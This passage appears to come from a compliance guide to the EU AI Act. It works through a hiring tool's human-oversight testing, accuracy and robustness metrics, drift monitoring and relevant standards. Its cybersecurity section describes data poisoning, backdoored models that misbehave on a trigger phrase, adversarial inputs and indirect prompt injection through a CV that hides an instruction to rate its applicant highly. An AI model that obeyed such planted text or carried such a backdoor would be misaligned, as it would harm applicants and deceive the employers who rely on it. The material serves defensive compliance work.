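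The draft has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state, so a single "reject recommendation" button is unlikely to be enough. It also limits the residual risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. The draft covers biometric identification in about two pages, which include mechanisms to keep reviewers independent. Testing for automation bias shares a single page with four other headings, so the clause is unlikely to contain a full test protocol, and providers will probably have to design their own.

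prEN 18229-2 sets requirements and guidance for transparency, in any sector, for organisations that place AI systems on the market, according to CEN. Until it is final, the most useful substitute is ISO/IEC 12792, which Portail Qualité lists as published in 2025. It is a taxonomy of information elements, according to DIN's *Information technology*, meaning an organised list of what one might disclose about an AI system and what each item means.

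DIN's *Informationstechnologie* (2024), the contents list of an earlier draft, arranges these items by context, system, model and dataset. Some go beyond Article 13, such as effects on workplace practices and a comparison with alternative systems. The hiring company could use the comparison to report that recruiters working by hand found 60% of qualified applicants, which gives customers a baseline for the tool's 71% and 74%. A provider can use the taxonomy to spot missing information, but following it brings no presumption of conformity.

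ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems and extends an earlier specification on controllability, according to its Serbian catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISS, 2025). ETUC reported that the final ballot on ISO/IEC 42105 ran until 19 February 2026, but the Luxembourg sheet still listed it as under development in July.

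### What experiments on reviewers have found

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most similar to the hiring tool's use. 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, they picked candidates of different ethnic groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and professional recruiters might resist a biased AI more. Still, no provider should list "a recruiter reviews the ranking" as a control for bias just because it seems sensible.

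Professional expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions from an AI, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right on 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and on 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

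Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received error-free advice from a chatbot scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%.

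Some results are milder. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice.

Automation bias predates modern AI. In a flight simulation reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to flag those events.

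These figures vary so much with the task, the people and the kind of error that a provider has to measure its own catch rate rather than take one from the literature.

### A test with planted errors

AESIA's guide describes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see who notices. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because in live use it could cause real errors. The hiring company can develop this idea into a full test.

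1. Experts choose applications whose correct classification they agree on. The company makes two comparable sets of 50.

2. In each set, the tool shows 40 correct rankings and ten wrong ones. Five wrong rankings concern men and five concern women, with qualified people placed too low and unqualified people placed too high.

3. Twenty-four recruiters from several customers each work through one set with the tool's rankings and the other without any. The company varies the order, and which set carries the rankings, so that neither practice nor an easier set distorts the comparison.

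4. Before anyone starts, the compliance manager signs the criteria in the table below. The 70% floor comes from a pilot in which recruiters without the tool judged about 80% of such applications correctly, and the company decided to tolerate a loss of at most 10 points.

| Measure | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong rankings that recruiters correct | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 70% or more | 78%, lower end 70.4%: pass |
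| Share of correct rankings that recruiters wrongly change | At most 10% | 6%: pass |
| Difference between errors about men and errors about women | At most 5 percentage points | 85% corrected for men, 71% for women, a gap of 14 points: fail |

The second measure is necessary because a recruiter who overrode everything would correct every error. The third shows that these recruiters accept an unjustified ranking more readily when it concerns a woman, which an average would not reveal. Their review would therefore widen the gap that the company worked to close in the model.

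The confidence interval needs a different calculation from the one for the release test. A careless recruiter misses many errors, so the 240 planted errors are not independent trials. The company should calculate one rate per recruiter and base the interval on the spread between those rates. If the rates have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, the lower end of the interval is 78 − 2.07 × 18/√24, or 70.4%. Treating all 240 errors as independent would give 72.8% and make the result look safer than it is.

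Without the tool's rankings, the recruiters judged 84% of the same applications correctly. The 6-point difference is due to over-reliance on the tool, and the recruiters misjudged the other 16% because those applications are hard to judge. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is difficult to prove in practice because nobody knows the correct answer for many of the decisions under review. Here the company knows the correct answers because experts determined them beforehand.

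The test takes 120 hours of recruiters' time at three minutes an application. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that empirical tests are expensive, require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and may not carry over to another context. They suggest combining the tests with checklists, for instance by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. The hiring company could run the full test for each major change to the screen or the model and use a checklist for small changes.

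The first of two remaining weaknesses is that one ranking in five is wrong in this test, and people look harder when errors are common. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The catch rate in real use is therefore probably below 78%. To counter this problem, airport security inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images during normal shifts and tells the screener immediately afterwards. A hiring tool could do the same with invented applicants, though AESIA would object.

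The other weakness is that recruiters can correct only the decisions they review. If 150 applications fall below the cut-off and a recruiter reads ten at random, even a perfect recruiter would rescue, on average, only one in fifteen of the people wrongly placed there. Random picks are a good way to detect errors but correct few of them, so the risk register should record them as reducing harm only slightly.

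A bad result could also have consequences under data protection law. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under that law if the lender draws strongly on it. If a test showed that recruiters almost never departed from the ranking, a rejected applicant could argue that the tool had made the decision and that the stricter rules for automated decisions applied.

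### Whether oversight shifts the blame

The main objection to human oversight is best known as the "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argues that the human in an automated system absorbs the blame for failures they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

A fatal accident in Arizona shows how this can happen. In 2018 an Uber test car under automated control killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking away from the road. US investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted the company for not guarding against driver complacency. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

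Ben Green extends the argument to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, he concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The rules then do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to use.

The AI Act places the legal duties on the provider and the employer, and none on R-17. This protects R-17 only partly. How far a person followed the instructions will matter if harm occurs, according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An employer with a signed training record can easily blame R-17 personally for a bad rejection.

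Better proposals start with the institution. Green proposes that organisations justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before anyone relies on it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, draws on democratic design and assumes that overseers will sometimes fail. The remedies include limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. For the hiring tool, this could mean that recruiters take turns reviewing the random picks and a second person rereads a sample of their work.

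*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and suitable intentions. Fatigue undermines self-control, and a bonus for filling vacancies quickly undermines suitable intentions. If the employer has removed any of the four conditions, it has little basis for blaming R-17.

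Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision is a weak substitute for telling them that the AI system can make errors. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested both messages in *Check the Box!*, a study of people selecting applicants with an AI dashboard. Participants who were told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who were told that they were responsible for the decision did not.

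Testing supports these replies because it measures what people do instead of assuming it. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the organisation justifies it only afterwards. A criterion signed in advance prevents this. It also means that the company is responsible for fixing the failed third measure, by changing the screen, the training or the model, rather than blaming the 24 recruiters.

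A measured catch rate supports relying on human review only if working conditions match the test. A rate measured at three minutes per application does not show how well a recruiter would do in 40 seconds. The company should therefore state the time per review in its instructions and compare it with the review times in the logs. If an employer consistently allows less time, the company can no longer count human review as a control for that customer.

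## Accuracy and robustness: Article 15

Recruiters can correct only the rankings they review, so most applicants depend on the tool ranking them properly. Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks.

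In its standardisation request, the European Commission defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform its intended task, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. A provider that declares only the percentage of correct results may therefore not show how well its system performs that task.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

The hiring tool's first test, on 2,000 applications, gave these results.

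| | Shortlisted | Not shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 450 | 190 |
| Unqualified | 86 | 1,274 |

TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022), a specification on measuring how well models classify, gives formulas for the three most common metrics. Recall is another name for the true positive rate used in the bias tests.

| Metric | What it measures | Calculation | Result and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all applicants whom the tool sorts correctly | (450 + 1,274) / 2,000 | 86.2% ± 1.5 points |
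| Precision | Share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified | 450 / 536 | 84.0% ± 3.1 points |
| Recall | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists | 450 / 640 | 70.3% ± 3.5 points |

The margins don't cover mistakes in the experts' marks, or a new customer whose applicants differ from those in the test.

Accuracy looks respectable because the tool correctly rejects most unqualified people, who outnumber the 190 qualified people it misses. A rival tool could also make 276 mistakes, but miss 86 qualified people and shortlist 190 unqualified ones. Its accuracy would also be 86.2%, but its recall would be 86.6% and its precision 74.5%. Recruiters using the rival would read 744 applications instead of 536 and find 104 more qualified people.

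Accuracy also changes with the mix of applicants. In the test, 32% of applicants were qualified. If only 10% of an employer's applicants are qualified, and the unchanged tool classifies qualified and unqualified applicants correctly at the same rates as before, its accuracy rises to 91.3% and its precision falls to 55%.

The provider should choose the metric by considering whom each kind of mistake harms. A qualified applicant whom the tool misses loses the chance of a job, whereas a recruiter can reject an unqualified one on the shortlist in a few minutes. The company therefore sets its minimum for recall. It still has to watch precision, because a tool that shortlisted everyone would have perfect recall without helping the recruiter choose.

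Other systems need a different choice. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that selects safe videos for children, which should favour precision because hiding a few harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. It also suggests that a shop might favour recall in a system that detects shoplifters, and tolerate false alarms. That example needs more care under the AI Act, because a false alarm harms the innocent customer stopped by a guard, and Article 9 covers risks to that person's rights.

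The hiring company already declares the recall of its retrained tool in its instructions, 74% for men and 71% for women. It should add the margin of error (about 4 points for each rate), the precision, and the share of qualified people in the test data. Without that last figure, a customer can't tell whether to expect the same precision.

### Robust accuracy and a test with rewritten CVs

Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness has no fixed meaning until someone specifies "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For the hiring tool, the shortlisting decision should stay correct when an applicant presents the same career differently.

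Robust accuracy measures this. It is the share of cases that a system still gets right under every change in a stated set:

robust accuracy = (number of cases *i* where *f*(*t*(*x*ᵢ)) = *y*ᵢ for every *t* in *T*) / *n*

Here *x*ᵢ is an application, *y*ᵢ the correct decision, *f* the tool, *n* the number of applications and *T* the set of changes, which includes making no change.

To test the retrained tool, the company takes 500 fresh applications that experts have marked, 160 of them from qualified people. It makes four new versions of each CV: one with a two-column layout, one with a different date format, one with the sections in another order, and one with reworded sentences. A language model can do the rewording, but it might turn "helped to run a team" into "ran a team". Two recruiters therefore compare each reworded CV with the original and correct any change of meaning.

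That check is essential. AESIA's robustness guide (2025) describes a test for a system that detects false reports to the police, in which the tester randomly changes 5% of the words in each report. In a 400-word CV, that would be 20 words, and one of them might be "accountant". If the tool then changed its decision, the new decision might be correct.

Before the test, the company decides that no single change may alter more than 5% of decisions.

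| Version | Correct decisions | Changed decisions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 435 (87.0%) | | | |
| Two columns | 425 (85.0%) | 22 (4.4%) | 16 | 6 |
| New date format | 430 (86.0%) | 9 (1.8%) | 7 | 2 |
| Sections reordered | 428 (85.6%) | 15 (3.0%) | 11 | 4 |
| Reworded | 410 (82.0%) | 43 (8.6%) | 34 | 9 |
| All versions together | 375 (75.0%) correct in every version | 80 (16.0%) changed in at least one | 60 | 20 |

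The tool is not robust to rewording. Its robust accuracy is 75%, 12 points below its ordinary accuracy. No single change lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, but different changes affected different people, so the combined drop was larger. In total, 60 applicants whom the tool sorted correctly would have got the wrong result if they had presented the same career in another form.

Recall also falls if we count only the applicants the tool shortlisted from every version of their CV. It shortlisted 116 of the 160 qualified applicants (72.5%) from their original CVs, but only 94 (58.8%) from every version. This is below the 60% that recruiters find by hand, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody has tested whether rewording a CV would also change the recruiters' decisions.

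Robust accuracy describes the worst case. It can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds changes, so the figure can't be interpreted without the list of changes tested. Each real applicant sends only one version, so the tool's average accuracy across the five versions, 85.1%, is closer to what an employer would see. The company should report both figures.

Counting changed decisions does not require anyone to establish the right answer first, because the tester compares the tool's outputs with each other, as ISO/IEC (2025) notes in a draft on testing neural networks. The company can therefore run the same rewrites on thousands of unmarked applications and reserve its experts' time for the cases where the decision changed.

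### Measured drops in performance

Experiments have found that harmless changes of wording can affect a language model's answers. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages to language models without changing the clinical facts, for instance by adding typos, extra spaces or uncertain phrasing. The models' recommendations that patients manage their condition at home rose by 7 to 9%.

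Moving from a simplified test to a realistic setting can matter as much. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examines language models screening job applicants. Earlier tests had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed differences between groups. When the prompts also contained realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%.

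Accuracy dropped most when people used the models. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested language models and 1,298 members of the public on ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used other sources.

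Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, so the exact figures don't apply to a tool built in 2027. The hiring company can still learn from the medical study that a model's score is a poor guide to the results once a recruiter is using it. The company therefore needs its test with planted errors as well as its accuracy figures.

### Faults and fail-safe plans

A system can also fail because something around it breaks. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Such plans are optional, but resilience is required, so a provider without one needs another way to handle the same faults. AESIA's guide quotes a recital that mentions mechanisms for safely interrupting a system when it detects certain anomalies or operates outside set boundaries.

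The hiring tool's most dangerous faults are the ones nobody notices. For example, if the tool can't read a scanned CV and scores it 0.05, the recruiter sees a weak applicant and has no reason to suspect a technical problem. The tool should give no score when it lacks the information to calculate one.

| Fault | Fail-safe response | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can't extract the text of a CV. | It gives no score and adds the CV to a list that a recruiter must read. | Submit 300 damaged files. |
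| The degree database doesn't respond. | It retries, then shows all applications in order of arrival, with a notice. | Disconnect the database during a trial run. |
| A new model version gives implausible scores. | The company restores the previous version. | Install a deliberately broken version in the test environment. |

A backup helps only if it doesn't share the main system's fault. For example, switching to the previous model version won't help with unreadable scans if both versions rely on the same software to extract text.

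Under ISO/IEC's draft, robustness can come from organisational measures, such as handing control to a person. When it does, the tester has to check whether the system reliably detects the condition that should trigger the handover. If all 300 damaged files reach the manual list, the true failure rate on such files is probably below 1%. The company also needs a limit on false alarms, perhaps 2% of readable CVs, or recruiters will get a long manual list and stop reading it.

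### Feedback loops

Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that keep learning after sale must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. This requirement is stricter than the one in Article 9, from which lawmakers dropped the phrase.

It isn't obvious that a model retrained every quarter "continues to learn", but AESIA's guide applies the term to systems that learn through scheduled data collection and progressive updates, as well as those that learn automatically. The hiring company should accept that reading, because its tool has the problem the rule addresses.

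Suppose the company retrains the tool on recruiters' decisions and treats everyone they didn't select as unqualified. In the first test, 1,464 applicants fell below the cut-off, and 190 of them were qualified. If recruiters had read none of those applications, 13% of their "unqualified" labels would be wrong, and the company would train the next model on those errors. That model might then rank similar people even lower, and its rankings would look correct when checked against the company's records.

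The company can break the feedback loop by treating unread applications as unknown. The ten applications picked at random for each vacancy give it some independent evidence about people below the cut-off. If 150 applications fall below the cut-off and a recruiter reads ten, each of the ten should count 15 times in training, so that the low-ranked group keeps its proper weight. Recruiters should judge these applications before seeing the scores, as in the oversight design, because otherwise the scores will influence the new training data.

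Marks that experts give applications without seeing the ranking provide a further check. ISO/IEC's draft requires organisations to test a continuously learning network on both new and earlier data, and to keep the results. If a new version performs better on last quarter's decisions but worse on the expert-marked applications, it may only have become better at reproducing the previous version's rankings.

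### Monitoring for drift after release

A model's performance can decline even if the model stays the same, because applicants and jobs change. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to regularly collect data from actual use and check the system against the thresholds used before release, at a frequency that depends on the risk. Expert marking is too expensive to do every week, so the company needs a cheaper way to monitor performance between rounds of marking.

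One candidate is the population stability index, which lenders use to monitor credit scores. The company divides the scores from its release test into five bands that each contain 20% of applications. Every month it calculates

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

where *e* is a band's share at release, *a* is its share now, and the sum runs over the five bands. If nothing has changed, the result is close to zero. Suppose that many applicants start using chatbots to polish their CVs.

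| Score band | At release | This month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 8% | 0.110 |
| Second | 20% | 14% | 0.021 |
| Third | 20% | 18% | 0.002 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |

The total is 0.23. Lenders often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift. The company has set its alarm at 0.2, so this month's result triggers it. The company calculates the index only when it has at least 500 applications, because with 40, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.1 on average.

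The alarm triggers a check, because it does not prove that the tool has become less accurate. Within two weeks, experts assess 300 recent applications from men and 300 from women. About 90 of the women will probably be qualified, and if the tool still shortlists 71% of them, the lower end of the confidence interval will be 61.6%, just above the minimum. If either group falls below 60%, the tool stops ranking and shows applications in order of arrival until a corrected version passes.

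The index does not detect some kinds of drift. If employers start to value different skills, the scores may keep the same distribution while their meaning changes. The company therefore repeats the expert check every six months, even if the alarm has not gone off.

### Standards for measuring performance

The introduction to TS 4213 warns that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the others. Besides giving formulas, the specification covers choosing a fair baseline, keeping test data from leaking into training, and testing whether a difference could be due to chance.

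One of these, the McNemar test, suits the CV experiment well. It considers only the cases where two versions give different results. If rewording made the tool neither better nor worse, the 43 changed decisions should split about evenly. They split 34 to 9, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. The decisions changed by the two-column layout split 16 to 6, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty. That is weak evidence when the company has tested four changes. The specification also covers corrections for such multiple comparisons.

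A full international standard, ISO/IEC 4213, will replace the specification. According to ISO, the new standard also covers regression, clustering and recommendation, and its draft is open for comment by ISO's members. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026) gives the draft's date as July 2026.

ISO/IEC 23282 covers systems that process language, so it is more relevant to the hiring tool. According to StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI*, it defines evaluation methods and gives guidance on selecting, implementing and interpreting them. The contents list from DIN (2026), which published the German draft in September, includes automated metrics, protocols for human evaluation, and methods for individual tasks such as topic analysis and document search.

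For ranking, the draft lists precision and recall "at K", which count only the first K results. If a recruiter reads the first 30 applications and 21 of a vacancy's 25 qualified applicants are among them, precision at 30 is 70% and recall at 30 is 84%. These metrics reflect how recruiters work more closely than a single cut-off does. But if a vacancy attracts 60 qualified people, recall at 30 can't exceed 50%, so the company shouldn't average recall across vacancies without allowing for how many qualified applicants each one has.

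The European draft for computer vision, prEN 18281, is the most detailed of the group. It defines about 40 evaluation methods and matches them to tasks such as detecting objects or tracking them through a video. According to iTeh Standards' preview, every metric must be fully reproducible, and where classes are unbalanced, testers must use a suitable correction, such as balanced accuracy. For two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the shares that the system gets right in each. The hiring tool's balanced accuracy in the first test is (70.3% + 93.7%) / 2, or 82.0%. A tool that shortlisted nobody would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, although its ordinary accuracy would be 68%.

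The draft also states that its metrics describe performance at one point in time, under set conditions, and don't guarantee stable performance at other times or under other conditions. It has been at enquiry since March 2026, and iTeh Standards lists 3 March 2027 as its publication date, three days after the Commission's standardisation request expires.

#### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

A separate series of standards covers robustness, but only for neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Part 1 is an overview of existing methods, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). Part 2 covers formal methods, which Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes as a way to prove robustness properties. A formal method might prove that no change of up to 1% in a sensor reading can alter a decision. Formal methods are much harder to apply to CVs, because nobody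 can express every harmless rewording as a mathematical range.

Part 3, the December 2025 draft, covers statistical methods and is the most useful for the hiring company. One method measures how much performance drops between normal and abnormal conditions. Another applies a specific change, such as swapped letters, and counts the cases that fail. For both, the tester must set and justify a threshold beforehand, but the draft gives no values. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of changes, which the CV experiment doesn't include. A CV that is both reworded and laid out in two columns might fail even if each change alone is harmless.

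The draft separates unusual cases within the system's intended domain from cases outside it. For a speech recognition system intended for the German spoken in Germany, a noisy recording is an unusual case within the domain, while an Austrian speaker is outside it. The hiring company tested its tool on applications to German employers. It could also test the tool on Austrian CVs and publish the result as a warning, without claiming that the tool is suitable for Austria.

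Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards like these can give providers enough direction. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared repository of tests that providers could help update. A standard for recruitment could list the CV formats and rewordings that every tool must withstand. The hiring company would then no longer choose its own four changes, so it couldn't leave out the one its tool fails.

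### The new European drafts on accuracy and robustness

JTC 21 originally had one joint draft on accuracy and robustness. According to an older CEN project description, it was to set high-level requirements for any sector and provide a method for adapting them to particular uses. On 4 August 2026, the committee instead started two separate projects, CEN's Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, which is why neither appeared in Portail Qualité's July list.

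prEN 18229-4 will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on the accuracy of AI systems in any sector, according to CEN. Under the Commission's request, the accuracy standard must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics in light of the risks. Where justified, it must also set out metrics for particular kinds of system. No comparable summary of prEN 18229-5 is available, but the request requires the robustness standard to cover everything in Article 15(4), including feedback loops.

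AESIA's guide and the computer vision draft still use the joint draft's old number, prEN 18229-2. One German catalogue entry for CEN's draft pairs the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a summary of the transparency standard. A provider that orders by that title will probably receive the wrong document.

Work on both parts started so late that neither is likely to help with the first deadline. If the drafts move at the pace of EN 18286, both would have to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026, four months after work on them began, for the Commission to cite them before the rules apply to the hiring tool. The company should therefore plan to justify its own metrics, changes and alarm levels in its technical documentation.

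## Cybersecurity of AI systems: Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) deals with people who want the system to go wrong, whereas the rewritten CVs in the robustness test represented honest applicants. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. An applicant can be such a third party, because permission to submit a CV doesn't include permission to tamper with the ranking.

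The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address a list of attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI.

### The attacks on the list

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model learns something false. The hiring tool is exposed to this because the company retrains it every quarter on recruiters' decisions, and anyone who takes over a customer's account can enter false decisions.

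Model poisoning affects the pretrained components that a provider builds on. A poisoned language model might behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, so it could pass every accuracy test. The provider therefore depends heavily on knowing where a component came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause an AI model to make a mistake. An attacker searches for a change that works, so good average performance across ordinary rewordings is weak evidence that the model will resist attack.

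Confidentiality attacks extract information about the training data, the model or its instructions, sometimes from the system's answers alone. If an outsider could work out that a woman's CV was in the training data, her employer might learn that she had been looking for another job.

The last item, model flaws, covers weaknesses in a model's design or configuration that an attacker could exploit.

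| Attack | Prevent | Detect | Contain and repair | Evidence for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Named staff approve each batch. No employer supplies more than 2% of it. | Compare each employer's decisions with expert marks. | Remove the batch and retrain from the last clean version. | Source register, access rights, approval log |
| Model poisoning | Use known suppliers and check each component's fingerprint before loading it. | Test for unexpected behaviour after every update. | Restore the previous component and tell the supplier. | Component list, fingerprints, supplier agreement |
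| Adversarial examples | Accept only file types that the company has tested. | Compare the text in the file with what a reader sees. | Send the CV to a recruiter without a score. | Adversarial test report for each version |
| Confidentiality attacks | Remove names before training and limit queries per account. | Look for long runs of near-identical queries. | Suspend the account, assess the leak and inform those affected. | Query logs, privacy test report, incident plan |
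| Model flaws | Have someone outside the team review the design. | Run security tests before each release. | Fix or withdraw the version. | Review record, list of open flaws with owners |

An assessor should also ask whether each measure has ever worked. A fingerprint check that has never rejected anything may not be running. To test the check, the company could alter a copy of a component twice a year and confirm that the release script rejects it.

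### From threat assessment to measures in prEN 18282

CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), which entered enquiry in May, has a scope that closely follows Article 15(5). Findings from applying the draft feed into the Article 9 risk management system rather than a second one. According to the contents list, a provider first establishes the circumstances and the assets that need protection, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and finally selects measures. The hiring company might apply these steps to data poisoning as follows.

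| Step | Entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | The company retrains the tool on decisions from 80 employers, who log in over the internet. |
| Vulnerability | The training process treats every decision as genuine. |
| Threat | Someone with a stolen account enters false decisions to favour certain applicants. |
| Risk | The next model ranks similar applicants too high at all 80 employers. |
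| Measures | Two-step login, the 2% limit and the comparison with expert marks |
| Test | Staff add a labelled batch of false decisions to a copy of the training data. |
| Acceptance criterion | The comparison flags the batch. If staff let it through anyway, recall changes by less than 1 percentage point. |

For each attack on the list, the draft has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. "Control" here means limiting the attack's consequences over time, which is narrower than its usual meaning in a risk register. The draft also requires testers to address how much the attacker knows. For example, an applicant sees only the job advertisement, but someone with a recruiter's login can see scores and learn from them.

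The scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it probably contains few numerical limits. Organisational measures also get less weight than the scope suggests, because the recommended ones, such as an AI management system and good software engineering practice, are in an informative annex.

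If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, CEN's draft lets the provider use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. According to its introduction, the draft doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. The draft also excludes conventional IT security, so a company could follow every clause and still lose its applicants' data through an unpatched server.

### The link with the Cyber Resilience Act

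Conventional security is the main subject of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which covers "products with digital elements", meaning most connected hardware and software. Through the Omnibus, the European Union added Article 42(3) to the AI Act. A high-risk system within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies three conditions in Article 12(1) of that act:

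- The product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II of the same annex.
- The EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Because of the third condition, a provider can't rely on general security measures alone. According to a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, as well as risks to fundamental rights where relevant. Under a recital of the Omnibus, the benefit covers only what the declaration demonstrates. If the declaration demonstrates secure logins and prompt updates but omits poisoning, the provider must still prove protection against poisoning separately.

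Standards won't help much with this yet. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the standards programme for the Cyber Resilience Act has no part specific to AI. The programme's first standard, published on 18 November 2026, sets generic principles, and over 30 more standards are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

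Article 12(1) does not change the accuracy and robustness requirements, and Articles 9 to 14 still apply in full. For example, a hiring tool that changes its decisions when applicants reword their CVs has a robustness problem even if it is perfectly secured.

Some high-risk systems can't use the link. Medical devices are outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they have their own rules. The hiring tool may be outside it too. The act covers online services that support a product's functions, such as the cloud service behind a smart lock, but a tool that employers open only in a browser probably doesn't count as a product under the act. The company would then have to prove compliance with Article 15(5) directly, while a competitor selling installed software could use the link.

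Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools. A provider launching a hiring tool between those dates should have direct evidence ready that it meets Article 15(5).

The AI Act's conformity assessment normally covers both its own cybersecurity rules and those of the Cyber Resilience Act. For certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, that act's procedure applies to cybersecurity instead, even if the provider assesses everything else itself.

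Much of the evidence is useful under either law. The Cyber Resilience Act requires due diligence on third-party components, and manufacturers that find a vulnerability in one must report it to the component's maker. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and give more detail within 72 hours. Incident plans therefore need a contact who is available at weekends.

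*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps for preparing a security monitoring product that includes a language model. The steps are defining the scope, registering assets, producing evidence, mapping it to the law, listing gaps and assembling an audit pack. An assessor can use the pack to trace any risk through controls and policies to a legal objective.

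### Language models that read untrusted text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can mistake one for the other. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a document or web page that the system will read. For example, a CV might contain an instruction, invisible to the recruiter, to rate the applicant highly.

Article 15(5) doesn't mention prompt injection by name. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the article's list "not well-suited to AI agents", but considers the article's general wording broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation. The doctored CV also fits the article's category of inputs designed to cause a mistake. prEN 18282 defines prompt injection, though its clause on measures against threats to generative AI is only about a page long.

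#### How far models have improved

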